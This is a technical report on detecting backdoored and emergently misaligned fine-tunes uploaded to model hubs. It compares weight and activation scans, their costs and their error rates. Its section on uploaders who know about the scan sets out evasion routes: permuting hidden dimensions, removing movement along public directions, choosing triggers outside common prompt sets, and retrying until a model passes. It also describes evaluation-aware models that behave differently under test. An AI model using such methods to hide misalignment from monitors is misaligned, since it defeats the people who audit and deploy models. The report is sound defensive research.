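A classifier could still fail completely on adapters trained with a different method. One trained on ordinary LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on three variants of LoRA. But on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, it scored every benign adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. The classifier also needs inputs of a fixed shape, so base models with different matrix sizes need different classifiers.

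### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, combine weights with activations. Their method, WeightWatch, uses the weight difference to decide which directions to monitor and then checks each input as it arrives:

1. At each layer, subtract the base model's attention-output matrix from the derivative's, and do the same for the matrix that writes the MLP's output.
2. Take the top 20 left singular vectors of each difference as the directions to monitor.
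3. Run normal conversations through the derivative and record the lowest and highest cosine between any token's activation and each direction.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside any of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The example adapter writes along $(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose a token's activation is normally $(4,-3)$, which has a cosine of 0 with that direction. If the trigger adds $(6,8)$, the activation becomes $(10,5)$ and the cosine rises to 0.89. WeightWatch would flag this increase even if no one knew the trigger or what the model was about to do.

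Monitoring many directions might seem certain to cause constant false alarms, but Zhong and Raghunathan show that the rate falls as the system sees more inputs. If a new value comes from the same distribution as $n-1$ earlier ones, it has a $1/n$ chance of being the lowest and a $1/n$ chance of being the highest. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

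The method leaves out the last three layers, which gives 1,160 directions for Llama 2 7B. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 5%, or about 10% if the system keeps separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens, as this one does. The measured rate was much lower, presumably because many directions reach their extremes on the same inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine set-ups, all based on Llama 2 7B, in which a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Five used LoRA, three used full fine-tuning and one used reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback. In eight of the nine, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with false positives below 1%. They report these figures as their overall result, but in the ninth, a LoRA model with several alternative triggers, WeightWatch flagged 27% of prompts and 67% of completions.

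They attribute this failure to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the conversations that set the normal ranges. When they retrained the model with rarer trigger words, the share of prompts flagged rose to 53%, but the share of completions flagged rose only to 70%, so the common words were probably just part of the problem.

On the five reinforcement-learning models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging inputs by how far each model's activations were from its base model's. At a 2% false positive rate, this caught over 96% of triggered prompts for two models, but only 12%, 20% and 52% for the others. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% for all five. The total distance can therefore look normal even when the trigger is present, so an activation scan has to check the right directions.

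### Auditing released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used WeightWatch to look for undocumented behaviour in the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest cosine similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then described in at most ten words what each group had in common, and the researchers searched the descriptions for keywords.

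The researchers found 26 directions linked to emoji in Qwen, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen also used emoji most often, in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three models had directions linked to prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and the researchers confirmed that about 0.1% of a sample of it concerned Midjourney.

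Because the method can find a topic that makes up only 0.1% of the training data, it is promising for detecting diluted harmful data. But it missed political content, which matched no directions despite making up at least 1.7% of OLMo's sampled data. Many of the descriptions also gave little information beyond the conversations being multilingual or stopping mid-word.

### Why WeightWatch suits a deployer better than a hub

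An audit like this can reveal a behaviour only if some conversation in the collection activates it. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they could not find a backdoor if its trigger never appeared. Without user traffic, a hub would have to guess the trigger, as it would for an activation scan.

A deployer doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance, because triggered misalignment does harm only when the trigger arrives, and the deployer is already monitoring the model by then. In eight of the nine set-ups, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts before the model generated any text, early enough to block the request. But the deployer would have to act on the first alarm, because the method then widens the range it treats as normal and may miss the same trigger next time.

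A hub could still use the weights to narrow its search for triggers. It could run a large, varied set of prompts through the base model once and store each prompt's inputs to the matrices that adapters usually change, instead of just their average. Multiplying an upload's $\Delta W$ by these inputs would show which prompts the update affects most, and the hub could run only those through the upload. None of these papers tests this method, and it would miss a trigger unlike any prompt in the set.

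Neither the spectral detector's paper nor *Watch the Weights* tests an emergently misaligned model, with or without a trigger. WeightWatch seems more likely than the spectral detector to work on one, because it doesn't assume that the behaviour is simple. But it is weak against ordinary cues like those in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. A company that uses a model for coding will receive requests for Python strings from the first day, so these requests will become part of the normal range, as "2024" and "OpenAI" did.

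Zhong and Raghunathan's experiments on unlearning give a rough idea of how well the method handles broader cues. They monitored three models that other researchers had trained to forget or suppress a subject, and tried to flag any conversation that touched on it. WeightWatch flagged 91% of these conversations for Harry Potter and 95% for harmful content, but only 36% for hazardous biology and cybersecurity. These rates are optimistic for a deployer, because Zhong and Raghunathan first removed the subject from the conversations that set the normal ranges, and a deployer can't remove a cue it doesn't know about.

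## Uploaders who know about the scan

The error rates for WeightWatch, the spectral detector and the trait-space monitor can mislead, because they all come from models that nobody had adjusted to get past these scans. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads. The defence stopped 94% of the injections in a fixed set, but the paper treats such a figure as weak evidence until an independent attacker has adapted to the defence. It therefore reports a test in which a different model attacked the system, and gives the worst result across four kinds of attack. Scans of uploads need the same kind of test, run by someone who knows how the scan works and didn't build it.

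### Four assumptions

| Assumption | If it is false | What a hub can check |
|---|---|---|
| The upload comes from the base its page names | The scan measures the gap between two released models, or only the last step in a chain of fine-tunes | Whether another known base fits better |
| The upload's internal coordinates still match the base's | Weight differences and projections become meaningless | The size of the weight difference |
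| Misaligned models move along a known direction | A misaligned model can get a normal score | Other directions, and the model's answers |
| The uploader didn't adjust the model to pass | Published error rates no longer apply | Nothing directly |

All four matter to both kinds of scan, although a weight scan that uses only norms or singular values doesn't need the third.

Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that WeightWatch is "not adversarially robust". Their example is an uploader who reorders a model's hidden dimensions. The model behaves as before, but its weights no longer line up with the base's. They also point out that the size of the weight difference would expose this. If $P$ is the reordering and the fine-tune $W$ is close to its base $W_0$, then

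$$\|PW-W_0\|_F^2=\|W\|_F^2+\|W_0\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{Tr}(W_0^{\top}PW)\approx 2\,\|W_0\|_F^2$$

because the reordered weights have almost no correlation with the originals, which makes the last term small. The difference is then about 1.4 times as large as the base matrix itself, far more than ordinary fine-tuning produces. The check doesn't restore the original order, so the hub would have to list the model as unscannable or ask for a version that lines up with the base.

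Zhong and Raghunathan also tried computing their directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, without a base model. This method detected every backdoor in some models but did little better than chance in others.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker isn't adapting to their spectral detector, and call robustness to adaptive attackers an open problem. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* excludes deliberately hidden backdoors and evaluation-aware models, which behave differently when they recognise a test. Its monitor uses activations instead of answers, partly to be less sensitive to good behaviour put on for a test. But a model that recognises a test may have different activations then too.

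### Whether hiding weakens the behaviour

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that an uploader could evade their detector only by making the backdoor less effective. If that were generally true, a scan would limit the harm even from models it missed.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. The adapters turned Qwen2.5 1.5B into a classifier that recognises prompt injections, and the poisoned ones were trained to label an injection harmless when a trigger phrase came before it. Lelle tested them by running a set of prompts with different opening phrases. When none of these phrases resembled the trigger, the test missed six of the 30 poisoned adapters. All six came from batches in which the backdoor worked only 31% to 56% of the time on average, so the weaker backdoors were harder to find.

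A second trigger, which worked 67% to 90% of the time, did not fit this pattern. When the prompt set contained nothing like this trigger, the main test statistic was higher for a clean adapter than for two of the three poisoned ones. Lelle notes that an attacker who knows the common prompt sets could choose a trigger outside them.

Broad misalignment may be harder to hide than a single rule. Nadaf prevented broad misalignment by removing the persona subspace on every training example, but an uploader only needs a normal score on the hub's prompts. Researchers have also trained models to keep a harmful behaviour while evading a fixed activation probe.

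### Public and private references

If everything about a scan is public, an uploader can test models privately until one passes. Suppose the scan misses 2% of dangerous models. If someone trains 50 of them and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$$

Models made with the same recipe resemble one another, so the real chance would be lower. Still, the scan's average miss rate doesn't apply to an uploader who can choose among many attempts.

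If the scan is private, uploaders can test against it only through the hub, which can count and limit their attempts. The hub also reveals less if it gives uploaders a decision instead of a score. *Composable Trust for Language Models* makes the related point that attackers who see only a model's ordinary answers get no clear signal of whether an injection worked.

But the scan relies on fine-tunes on different harmful data moving in similar directions, and if they do, anyone can train an organism on a public dataset and get a direction close to the hub's. The hub may not be able to change its direction much by rewording the prompts that define it. When Nghiem and colleagues paraphrased or subsampled their prompts, the main axis of drift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 with the original.

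Suppose an uploader removes all movement along a public direction, and the hub's private direction has a cosine of $c$ with the public one. The private score then depends only on the part of the private direction perpendicular to the public one, which has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. For a cosine of 0.91, this length is 0.41, so the private score is at most 41% of the size of the remaining shift.

Private references therefore need to come from different data, layers or kinds of test, rather than small variations on a published reference. But a less similar direction may also be a worse detector, as the insecure-code direction was for medical organisms. In the trait-space study, honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together led to the same decisions on the held-out models as all seven traits, but the other sets of three tested missed more of the dangerous models. A hub that scanned with a random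 subset of traits each time would so lose accuracy on ordinary uploads.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy also hurts honest uploaders. If a private scan flags someone's harmless role-play model, the uploader can't reproduce the score, look for the training examples that caused it or show that the threshold is wrong. Outside researchers can't check the hub's error rates or whether it flags some kinds of model unfairly. For example, readers can see the problems with Syed's 99.6% accuracy only because he published how he calculated it. Deployers also can't repeat a private test on a copy they download.

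A reasonable compromise would be for the hub to publish the method, the makeup of the calibration set and the measured error rates, but keep the current prompts and reference organisms private. When it starts using a private set, it could publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do. An outside auditor could examine the set while it is in use. After replacing the set, the hub could release the old contents so that anyone could check them against the hash and confirm which test it had used.

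Appeals would work better if they were based on the model's answers instead of its score, because an uploader can read a misaligned answer and dispute it without seeing the private direction.

### Tests that fail for different reasons

Ten directions from similar organisms, all measured at one layer, provide little more than one test. A weight scan and an activation scan differ more from each other than those directions do. An evaluation-aware model can't react to a weight scan, because the scan doesn't run the model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues make this argument for examining weights, citing evidence that evaluation awareness grows with model size. An activation scan can catch changes that look unremarkable in each matrix but add up to a large shift.

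Lelle combined the prompt test with a weight test that measures how much the size of the update varies from matrix to matrix. The two scores were fairly closely related (rank correlation 0.74), but the weight test caught all six adapters that the prompt test missed.

The benefit disappeared on the 7B version of the same base model. The weight test ranked a random poisoned adapter above a random clean one only about 65% of the time, where 50% is chance. The best related statistic caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that passed all the clean ones. Changing the random seed affected these measurements more than poisoning did. If a hub had used the same combination on the larger model, its operators would have wrongly believed that both tests worked when only one did.

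Using two tests can also raise the false alarm rate. If either test can flag an upload and each wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, together they can wrongly flag up to 4%. Lelle reports no false alarms at the chosen thresholds, but that was practically guaranteed because Lelle set the thresholds using the scores of the same four clean adapters.

An uploader who knew about both tests would have to pass both while keeping the model's harmful behaviour. That is presumably harder than passing one, but Lelle's attacker only picks a trigger and doesn't adapt to either test, so the results don't measure how much harder.

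### Fresh prompts and later rescans

Drawing prompts at random from a large pool stops an uploader from preparing for an exact list. It also helps the scan find cues that nobody planted. Suppose 1% of the pool would set off a model's misalignment. A scan with 115 random prompts then has a 69% chance of including at least one of them ($1-0.99^{115}$). A second scan with new prompts raises the chance to 90%, while repeating the first set leaves it at 69%. Each draw gives a slightly different average, so the hub should run the base and the derivative on the same prompts.

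A single prompt with the right cue may not be enough to reveal misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on poisonous fish recipes, and it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to the fishing-trip question, 4.3% to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% to one about guests at a seafood dinner. A varied pool therefore needs several prompts for each context.

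Rescans give the hub an advantage because it can keep improving its tests after the uploader has committed to a file. If the hub stores each upload's average activations at every layer, it can check them against a new direction without running the model again. For a model with 48 layers and 5,120 entries per vector, the averages take up about half a megabyte at 16-bit precision. New prompts would still require another run, and a late detection helps people who already have the file only if the hub can reach them.

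### Provenance requirements

Rules about where a model came from make some false claims harder to make, though they don't detect misalignment. Lelle's analysis assumes that an attacker can't alter the base model, because its weights are public and anyone can verify them by hash. For an adapter, the hub can load its own verified copy of the base. It could also ask for the original fine-tune and do any merging or quantization itself, so that the file people download matches the one it scanned.

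Training data is much harder to verify. An uploader can describe a harmless dataset that wasn't used to train the model, and the hub would have to repeat the training to check. A hash can't show that a base model is aligned, so the hub would still need to trace each upload back to an original release.

Strict rules would exclude many honest people, particularly those who repackage models they didn't train. Verifying the base model and rescanning old uploads seem the best first measures, since neither depends on keeping anything secret and both require little from uploaders.

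### Catching accidents

A scan can help uploaders who would want to know that something is wrong, even if determined evaders get through. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that benign failures, as well as malicious changes, can produce a model that seems normal in most cases but behaves differently under specific conditions. An uploader with a bad dataset would benefit most from a public scan, which could reveal the problem before anyone else downloads the model. The hub could therefore publish one version of the scan for uploaders and keep private variations for its own checks.

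For accidental misalignment, the trait-space monitor could reasonably be used as its designers intended, to decide when a model needs behavioural evaluation. In 20 of 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged the model at or before the checkpoint where misaligned answers first exceeded 6%. It would work less well on models that are conditionally misaligned by accident.

A scan would also catch people who knowingly share a misaligned model without disguising it, and it would make evasion more work for the rest. A public "passed" label would be a mistake, though, because deployers might trust a model that someone had adjusted to pass the scan.

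## How hubs scan uploads now and where this check would fit

Hubs already scan uploads for malicious code and leaked passwords. None of their publicly documented scans tests how a language model behaves, so a misalignment check would need equipment and records that hubs don't yet have for this purpose.

### What Hugging Face scans

The Hugging Face hub runs three scans of its own, described in *Malware Scanning*, *Pickle Scanning* and *Secrets Scanning*. It also has scans by the security companies JFrog and Protect AI, described on two pages titled *Third-party scanner*. The documentation menu listed no other scans in July 2026. The hub also shows results from a malware database, as VirusTotal (2025) announced.

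| Scan | What it reads | When it runs | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, an antivirus program | Every file | At each commit (each time someone adds or changes files) | An "ok" or "infected" badge within minutes, and a warning if any file is unsafe |
| Pickle scan | Instructions in pickled files | At each upload of such a file | The code the file would import, with suspicious items highlighted |
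| TruffleHog | New and changed files, for passwords and access keys | At each push of changes | An email to the uploader if a key works |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Files in public repositories | Alongside the hub's own scans | A result on the hub |
| JFrog | Model files and any code inside them | Every few hours, in JFrog's Xray product | A result on the hub |
| VirusTotal | The file's hash | When someone opens the page | The file's status and a link to a public report |

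Many people save weights in pickle, a Python format for storing objects. A pickled file is a list of instructions that Python follows when it loads the file, and an attacker can add instructions that run other code. The hub's scanner reads the instructions without running them. Hugging Face warns that this scan is "not 100% foolproof".

JFrog's scanner also analyses what any code in a model file would do, because such code isn't always malicious. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, Xray and Hugging Face each flag some models that the other does not. Hugging Face's VirusTotal check only compares a file's hash with those of files that VirusTotal has already analysed, so a new file has no result.

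These scans sometimes miss malicious code too. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model included a script that installed data-stealing software. The copy topped Hugging Face's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The attackers may have inflated the count. In November, a malicious repository that contained no weights drew no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled it the same day.

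### Why a safe file can contain a misaligned model

Hugging Face developed safetensors as an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, shape and number format of each matrix, followed by the numbers themselves. A program that loads the file copies these numbers into memory without running any code from it, which rules out the pickle attack.

The model's behaviour depends on the numbers in the file, and the format doesn't restrict their values. Two adapters trained with the same settings, one on reckless sports advice and one on safe advice, can have files with the same header and size. An antivirus program would treat them the same, because it looks for signatures of known malware and neither file contains any. Microsoft also distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from harmful behaviour learned in training, and recommends malware scanning as the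 first defence against malicious code.

### Microsoft's curated catalogue

The model catalogue in Microsoft's Foundry service (formerly Azure AI) includes a curated collection. Dang, of the security company HiddenLayer, describes how the company's scanner checks open models before Microsoft adds them to the collection. The model card then shows the result.

HiddenLayer (2024) lists checks for malware, known vulnerabilities, backdoors and integrity. The examples given for the backdoor check are code execution and network calls, which are ordinary software threats, so it doesn't appear to test the model's behaviour. The integrity check examines a model's layers and matrices for tampering, but the announcement gives no error rates and doesn't mention misalignment. A Microsoft post from March 2025 lists the same four checks, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility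 AI models for malware*.

A scan that takes little compute is more useful on a hub where anyone can publish at any time than in a curated collection, which could run a full behavioural evaluation on every model before listing it.

### The nearest existing checks

No hub, scanner company or public institute appears to have tested uploads for emergent misalignment, whether by grading answers or by measuring activations. Several have built related tools, mostly to detect backdoors.

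Microsoft's research scanner, announced in February 2026, comes closest to an activation scan. It first prompts a model to reproduce memorised training text, because backdoored models tend to leak their poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious phrases and measures how each one affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much less random. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner can work without being given the trigger in advance, but it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Conditional misalignment produces many different answers, so the scanner would probably be less effective against it.

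Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reported that AI agents could find small malicious edits in a model's weights. Microsoft's advice includes comparing every checkpoint with its declared base, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The malicious edits make large changes to a few weight vectors, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. A comparison that looks for such edits is therefore unlikely to find emergent misalignment, which comes from ordinary fine-tuning on bad data.

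Microsoft also recommends scanning every upload for unusual weights or behaviour, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects in the same article that Microsoft gives no operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs for auditing with agents. He is right that a hub would need these figures to plan a scan. Microsoft is also developing automated weight analysis, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

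Other tools are for people who are about to use a model. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* presents a two-stage method for finding backdoored adapters before deployment. Tencent's open-source scanner can run jailbreak tests on a model the user chooses, according to Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026). These tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they would mostly find uncensored models.

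### What a misalignment check would need

To scan an upload for misalignment, the hub must identify its base model, whereas a malware scanner can check a file on its own. The name on the model card isn't enough, even when the uploader is honest. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, found that systems can retrieve the wrong model by name after the original owner deletes or transfers it. The hub should therefore identify each base by the hash of its files. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They recommend using cryptographic signatures for this and recording a missing signature as an open risk.

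The hub also needs software that can load many model architectures and record the residual stream at each layer. Some uploads include their own Python code for loading the model, and running that code would let the uploader attack the scanner. The hub should use its own implementation of each common architecture and list other models as unscanned.

Even then, it should load models on isolated machines with no passwords and no internet access. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in a Hugging Face software library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

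An upload can include its own chat template, which puts markers and standing instructions around a user's message. If the hub used that template for the derivative and the original one for the base, the difference in text would shift the activations even if the weights were identical. The hub should run both models with the same template, ideally once with the upload's and once with the original.

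An activation scan also needs accelerators (the chips that run large models) with enough memory to hold the weights. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140. A weight scan can run on ordinary processors and examine one matrix at a time.

Each base model also needs its own model organisms, harmless derivatives and thresholds, so it makes sense to start with the base models that have the most derivatives.

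Finally, the hub needs a record of each scan, because a score has no fixed meaning. A projection of 2.4 might be above one version's threshold and below the next one's. The record should contain:

- the hashes of the upload and its base
- the precision and chat template
- the versions of the prompts, reference directions and thresholds
- the scores, the date and any later behavioural results.

It should also distinguish between a model that is queued for a scan, one that failed to load and one whose base has no references. On Hugging Face, a missing malware badge can mean that a file is queued or that the scan failed. This ambiguity matters little when most scans take minutes, but a model whose base has no references might remain unscanned for years.

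### A staged design

The sequence below combines ideas from several sources. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using activations to decide when to evaluate behaviour, and Microsoft and NVIDIA put provenance first, but nobody appears to have proposed or tested the whole sequence.

| Stage | What enters | What the hub does | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base | Every language model that passes the file scans | Reads the metadata, confirms the original base and looks for an earlier result with the same hash | Models with a confirmed base and references go to stage 2; exact copies receive the earlier result; the hub lists the rest as unscanned |
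| 2. Weights | Models from stage 1 | Measures the size of the update and its overlap with known organisms | A score that sets the model's place in the queue |
| 3. Activations | Models with high or unclear weight scores, popular models and a random sample of the rest | Runs the base and the derivative on the same prompts and compares the shift with several directions | Models above the threshold go to stage 4; the others keep a dated result |
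| 4. Behaviour | Models above the threshold and a few random ones | Samples answers and has a judge grade them | Models with misaligned answers go to stage 5; the others become calibration examples |
| 5. Person | Models with misaligned answers | Reads the answers, the model card and any explanation from the uploader | A decision |

Stage 1 should trace a chain of fine-tunes back to the original release, so that a cooking model built on a misaligned one doesn't get a clean result. Looking up files by hash, as VirusTotal does, lets the hub skip a second scan when someone reposts a file. A quantized copy has a different hash, so it needs its own scan.

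Stage 2 shouldn't clear any models, because weight tests miss too many misaligned ones. If a model never reaches stage 3, its record should show that only its weights were examined. An outside organisation could realistically run the weight scan, since outside companies already read this much data for other purposes. *4M Models Scanned* reports that Protect AI had scanned 4 million models by 2025. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes how Truffle Security searched 187 million files and found 221,303 working passwords and keys.

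For stage 3, the hub should add up the downloads of a model and all its repackaged copies, because each copy might look unpopular on its own. It would also have to check the totals often, because a weekly check could have missed the fake OpenAI repository, which showed 244,000 downloads in less than a day. Inflating a model's download count would only get the model scanned sooner.

To estimate how many misaligned models the earlier stages miss, the hub has to put some of the random sample through stage 4 whatever their scores. If it evaluated 300 low-scoring models from this sample and found none misaligned, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such models are misaligned ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$). This applies only to misalignment that the evaluation can detect.

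The evaluation in stage 4 needs at least 49 independent answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one from a model that gives them 6% of the time ($0.94^{49}\approx 0.05$). With 400 answers, the hub's estimate of that rate would usually be within about 2.3 percentage points of the true value. The hub should include questions that test for deception and questions about the fine-tune's subject, and it should ask some of them in other contexts, such as a coding task.

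The choice of judge can also change the results a lot. For a different task, detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, Help Net Security reports that the false positive rate of Tencent's scanner ranged from 1.20% to 18.67% depending on which language model it used as the judge. The hub should therefore record which judge it used. It should also treat the derivative's answers as untrusted text, because they could contain instructions aimed at the judge. Tencent's team separates untrusted text from the scanner's own instructions but doesn't claim that this always works.

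Flagged models that prove harmless in stage 4 would help calibrate the scan, because the laboratory tests include few real uploads that cause false alarms. The hub should combine these models with the random sample when it sets new thresholds, because using only false alarms would push the thresholds too high.

The stage 5 reviewer has to work out what kind of model the hub has found. It might be a research organism that its makers labelled honestly, a role-play model, or a customer-service model trained on bad data. The reviewer will also have to tell many uncensored models apart from misaligned ones. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or similar in July 2026. To make these distinctions, the reviewer will need to see the questions as well as the answers.

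## Cost and false alarms across a whole hub

Scanning activations before grading answers makes sense only if the scan costs much less than the grading and doesn't flag so many harmless models that the hub has to grade most uploads anyway. The cost depends on the number and size of the models. The number of false alarms also depends on how rare misaligned models are, which nobody seems to know.

### How many models there are

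*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reports more than 2 million public models in 2025, close to double the year before. Many of these aren't language models, so counts of derivatives are more useful. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. The Qwen total is 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. In the first seven months of 2026, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

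A single base has far fewer. Zhong and Raghunathan found over 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and over 1,000 of Qwen2.5 7B in July 2025. A more detailed count comes from Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, who ranked open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters by their derivatives on 7 January 2026. Six of those models had the following numbers:

| Base | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Merges | Quantized copies |
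|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 845 | 617 | 25 | 230 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 608 | 173 | 14 | 235 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 362 | 47 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 234 | 10 | 2 | 26 |
| LFM2 1.2B | 55 | 7 | 3 | 27 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

These counts leave out derivatives whose uploaders didn't name the base model. The counts vary just as much for larger models. Han and Takahashi found 3,353 fine-tunes and adapters for Llama 3.1 8B but 132 for Qwen3.5 27B.

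A hub couldn't scan everything in these counts. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) collected public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had more of them than any other model. The researchers excluded adapters that lacked licence information, used unsafe file formats or unusual LoRA settings, or were made for other kinds of task. They also removed files whose matrices didn't fit the stated base model or whose weights were enormous or not valid numbers. That left 958 adapters, with many different ranks and target layers. A hub would have to scan some of the files the researchers excluded, or list them as unscanned.

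The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of Hugging Face's figures, reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. If that holds for models, the 30,000 or so most downloaded account for nearly all use. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and they also take the least compute to scan.

### Computing time for one upload

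For each token it reads, a model uses each of its weights in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads 115 prompts of 50 tokens therefore needs about

$$2\times(7\times10^{9})\times115\times50\approx 8\times10^{13}$$

operations. Suppose that an accelerator manages $10^{14}$ operations a second in practice, and that the hub's storage delivers 1 gigabyte a second. The calculation then takes 0.8 seconds, but the weights fill 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and take 14 seconds to read. A weight scan has to read the same 14 gigabytes. For full-size uploads it saves the hub some accelerators, but hardly any time.

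Adapters are much quicker. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, a rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices contains

$$32\times2\times16\times(4{,}096+4{,}096)\approx 8.4\text{ million}$$

numbers, or about 17 megabytes. The base can stay in memory, so the hub reads each adapter in a fiftieth of a second and the whole scan takes less than a second. One accelerator could get through 100,000 adapters of one base in about a day, compared with 17 days for 100,000 full-size uploads.

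Suppose the hub's behavioural evaluation asks 48 questions and samples 50 answers to each, with 300 tokens per answer. That is 720,000 tokens, about 125 times as many as the scan processes. The judge model processes more tokens on top of these. Assume it has 70 billion parameters and reads every answer twice, once for alignment and once for coherence, with 600 tokens of instructions, question and answer each time.

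| Task | Tokens | Reading the weights | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation scan, full-size upload | 5,750 | 14 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Activation scan, adapter | 5,750 | 0.02 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Writing 2,400 answers | 720,000 | 14 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Judging them | 2.9 million | Already in memory | 67 minutes |

The full evaluation takes about 70 minutes, 280 times as long as scanning a full-size upload. Judging takes nearly all of that time, so a smaller judge would greatly reduce the gap. The 100 seconds for writing is optimistic, because a model writes tokens one at a time, which usually leaves some of the accelerator's capacity unused.

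The gap also depends on how many answers the hub collects from each model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* used only 72 answers per checkpoint, each up to 600 tokens long. This approach uses at most 7.5 times as many tokens as the scan and would take two to four minutes with the same judge. But 72 answers measure the misalignment rate only roughly. A model with a true rate of 4% would score above the study's 6% cut-off about one time in six, so some of the labels behind the published error rates are probably wrong.

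### Calibration for each base

Nghiem and colleagues describe calibration as the main up-front work in their method. It requires 12 training runs and more than 11,000 graded answers for each base model. On the assumptions above, with 300 tokens per training example, training takes up to 50 minutes, generating the answers takes a few minutes, and grading them takes about five hours.

The six hours of calibration take about as long as 1,500 activation scans of full-size models, or five or six of the 70-minute evaluations. If the hub would otherwise give every derivative the long evaluation, calibration saves time after about six derivatives. If it would settle for 72 answers from each, a base needs nearly 200 derivatives before calibration saves any time. Llama 3.2 1B easily has enough derivatives in either case. OLMo 2 1B has only six fine-tunes, so a hub might as well evaluate them all.

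A real calibration set would cost more than this because it would also need full fine-tunes, long harmless runs, and models fine-tuned more than once.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose a hub scans 100,000 derivatives and 0.5% of them are misaligned, a rate assumed only to show the arithmetic. At the trait-space study's error rates of 1.8% for misses and 2.0% for false alarms, the scan flags 491 of the 500 misaligned models and 1,990 of the 99,500 safe ones, so about one in five flagged models is misaligned.

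In general, if a share $p$ of the models is misaligned, $m$ is the false negative rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

In the study, 213 of the 218 flags (98%) were right, because 217 of the 468 checkpoints (46%) were dangerous. With the same scan and error rates, most of a hub's flags could be wrong, because safe models far outnumber misaligned ones there.

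| Share misaligned | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | At the upper ends of the published intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,910 | 1,900 | 72% | 54% |
| 0.5% | 491 | 1,990 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.05% | 49 | 1,999 | 2% | 1% |

The last column assumes a 3.6% miss rate and a 4.4% false alarm rate. If 0.5% of models were misaligned, 56% of flags would be right at the lower ends of the intervals (0.4% for both rates). The false alarm rate matters far more here than the miss rate. At the error rates of the single "evil" persona vector, these 100,000 models would produce more than 25,000 false flags, and about one flag in 54 would be right.

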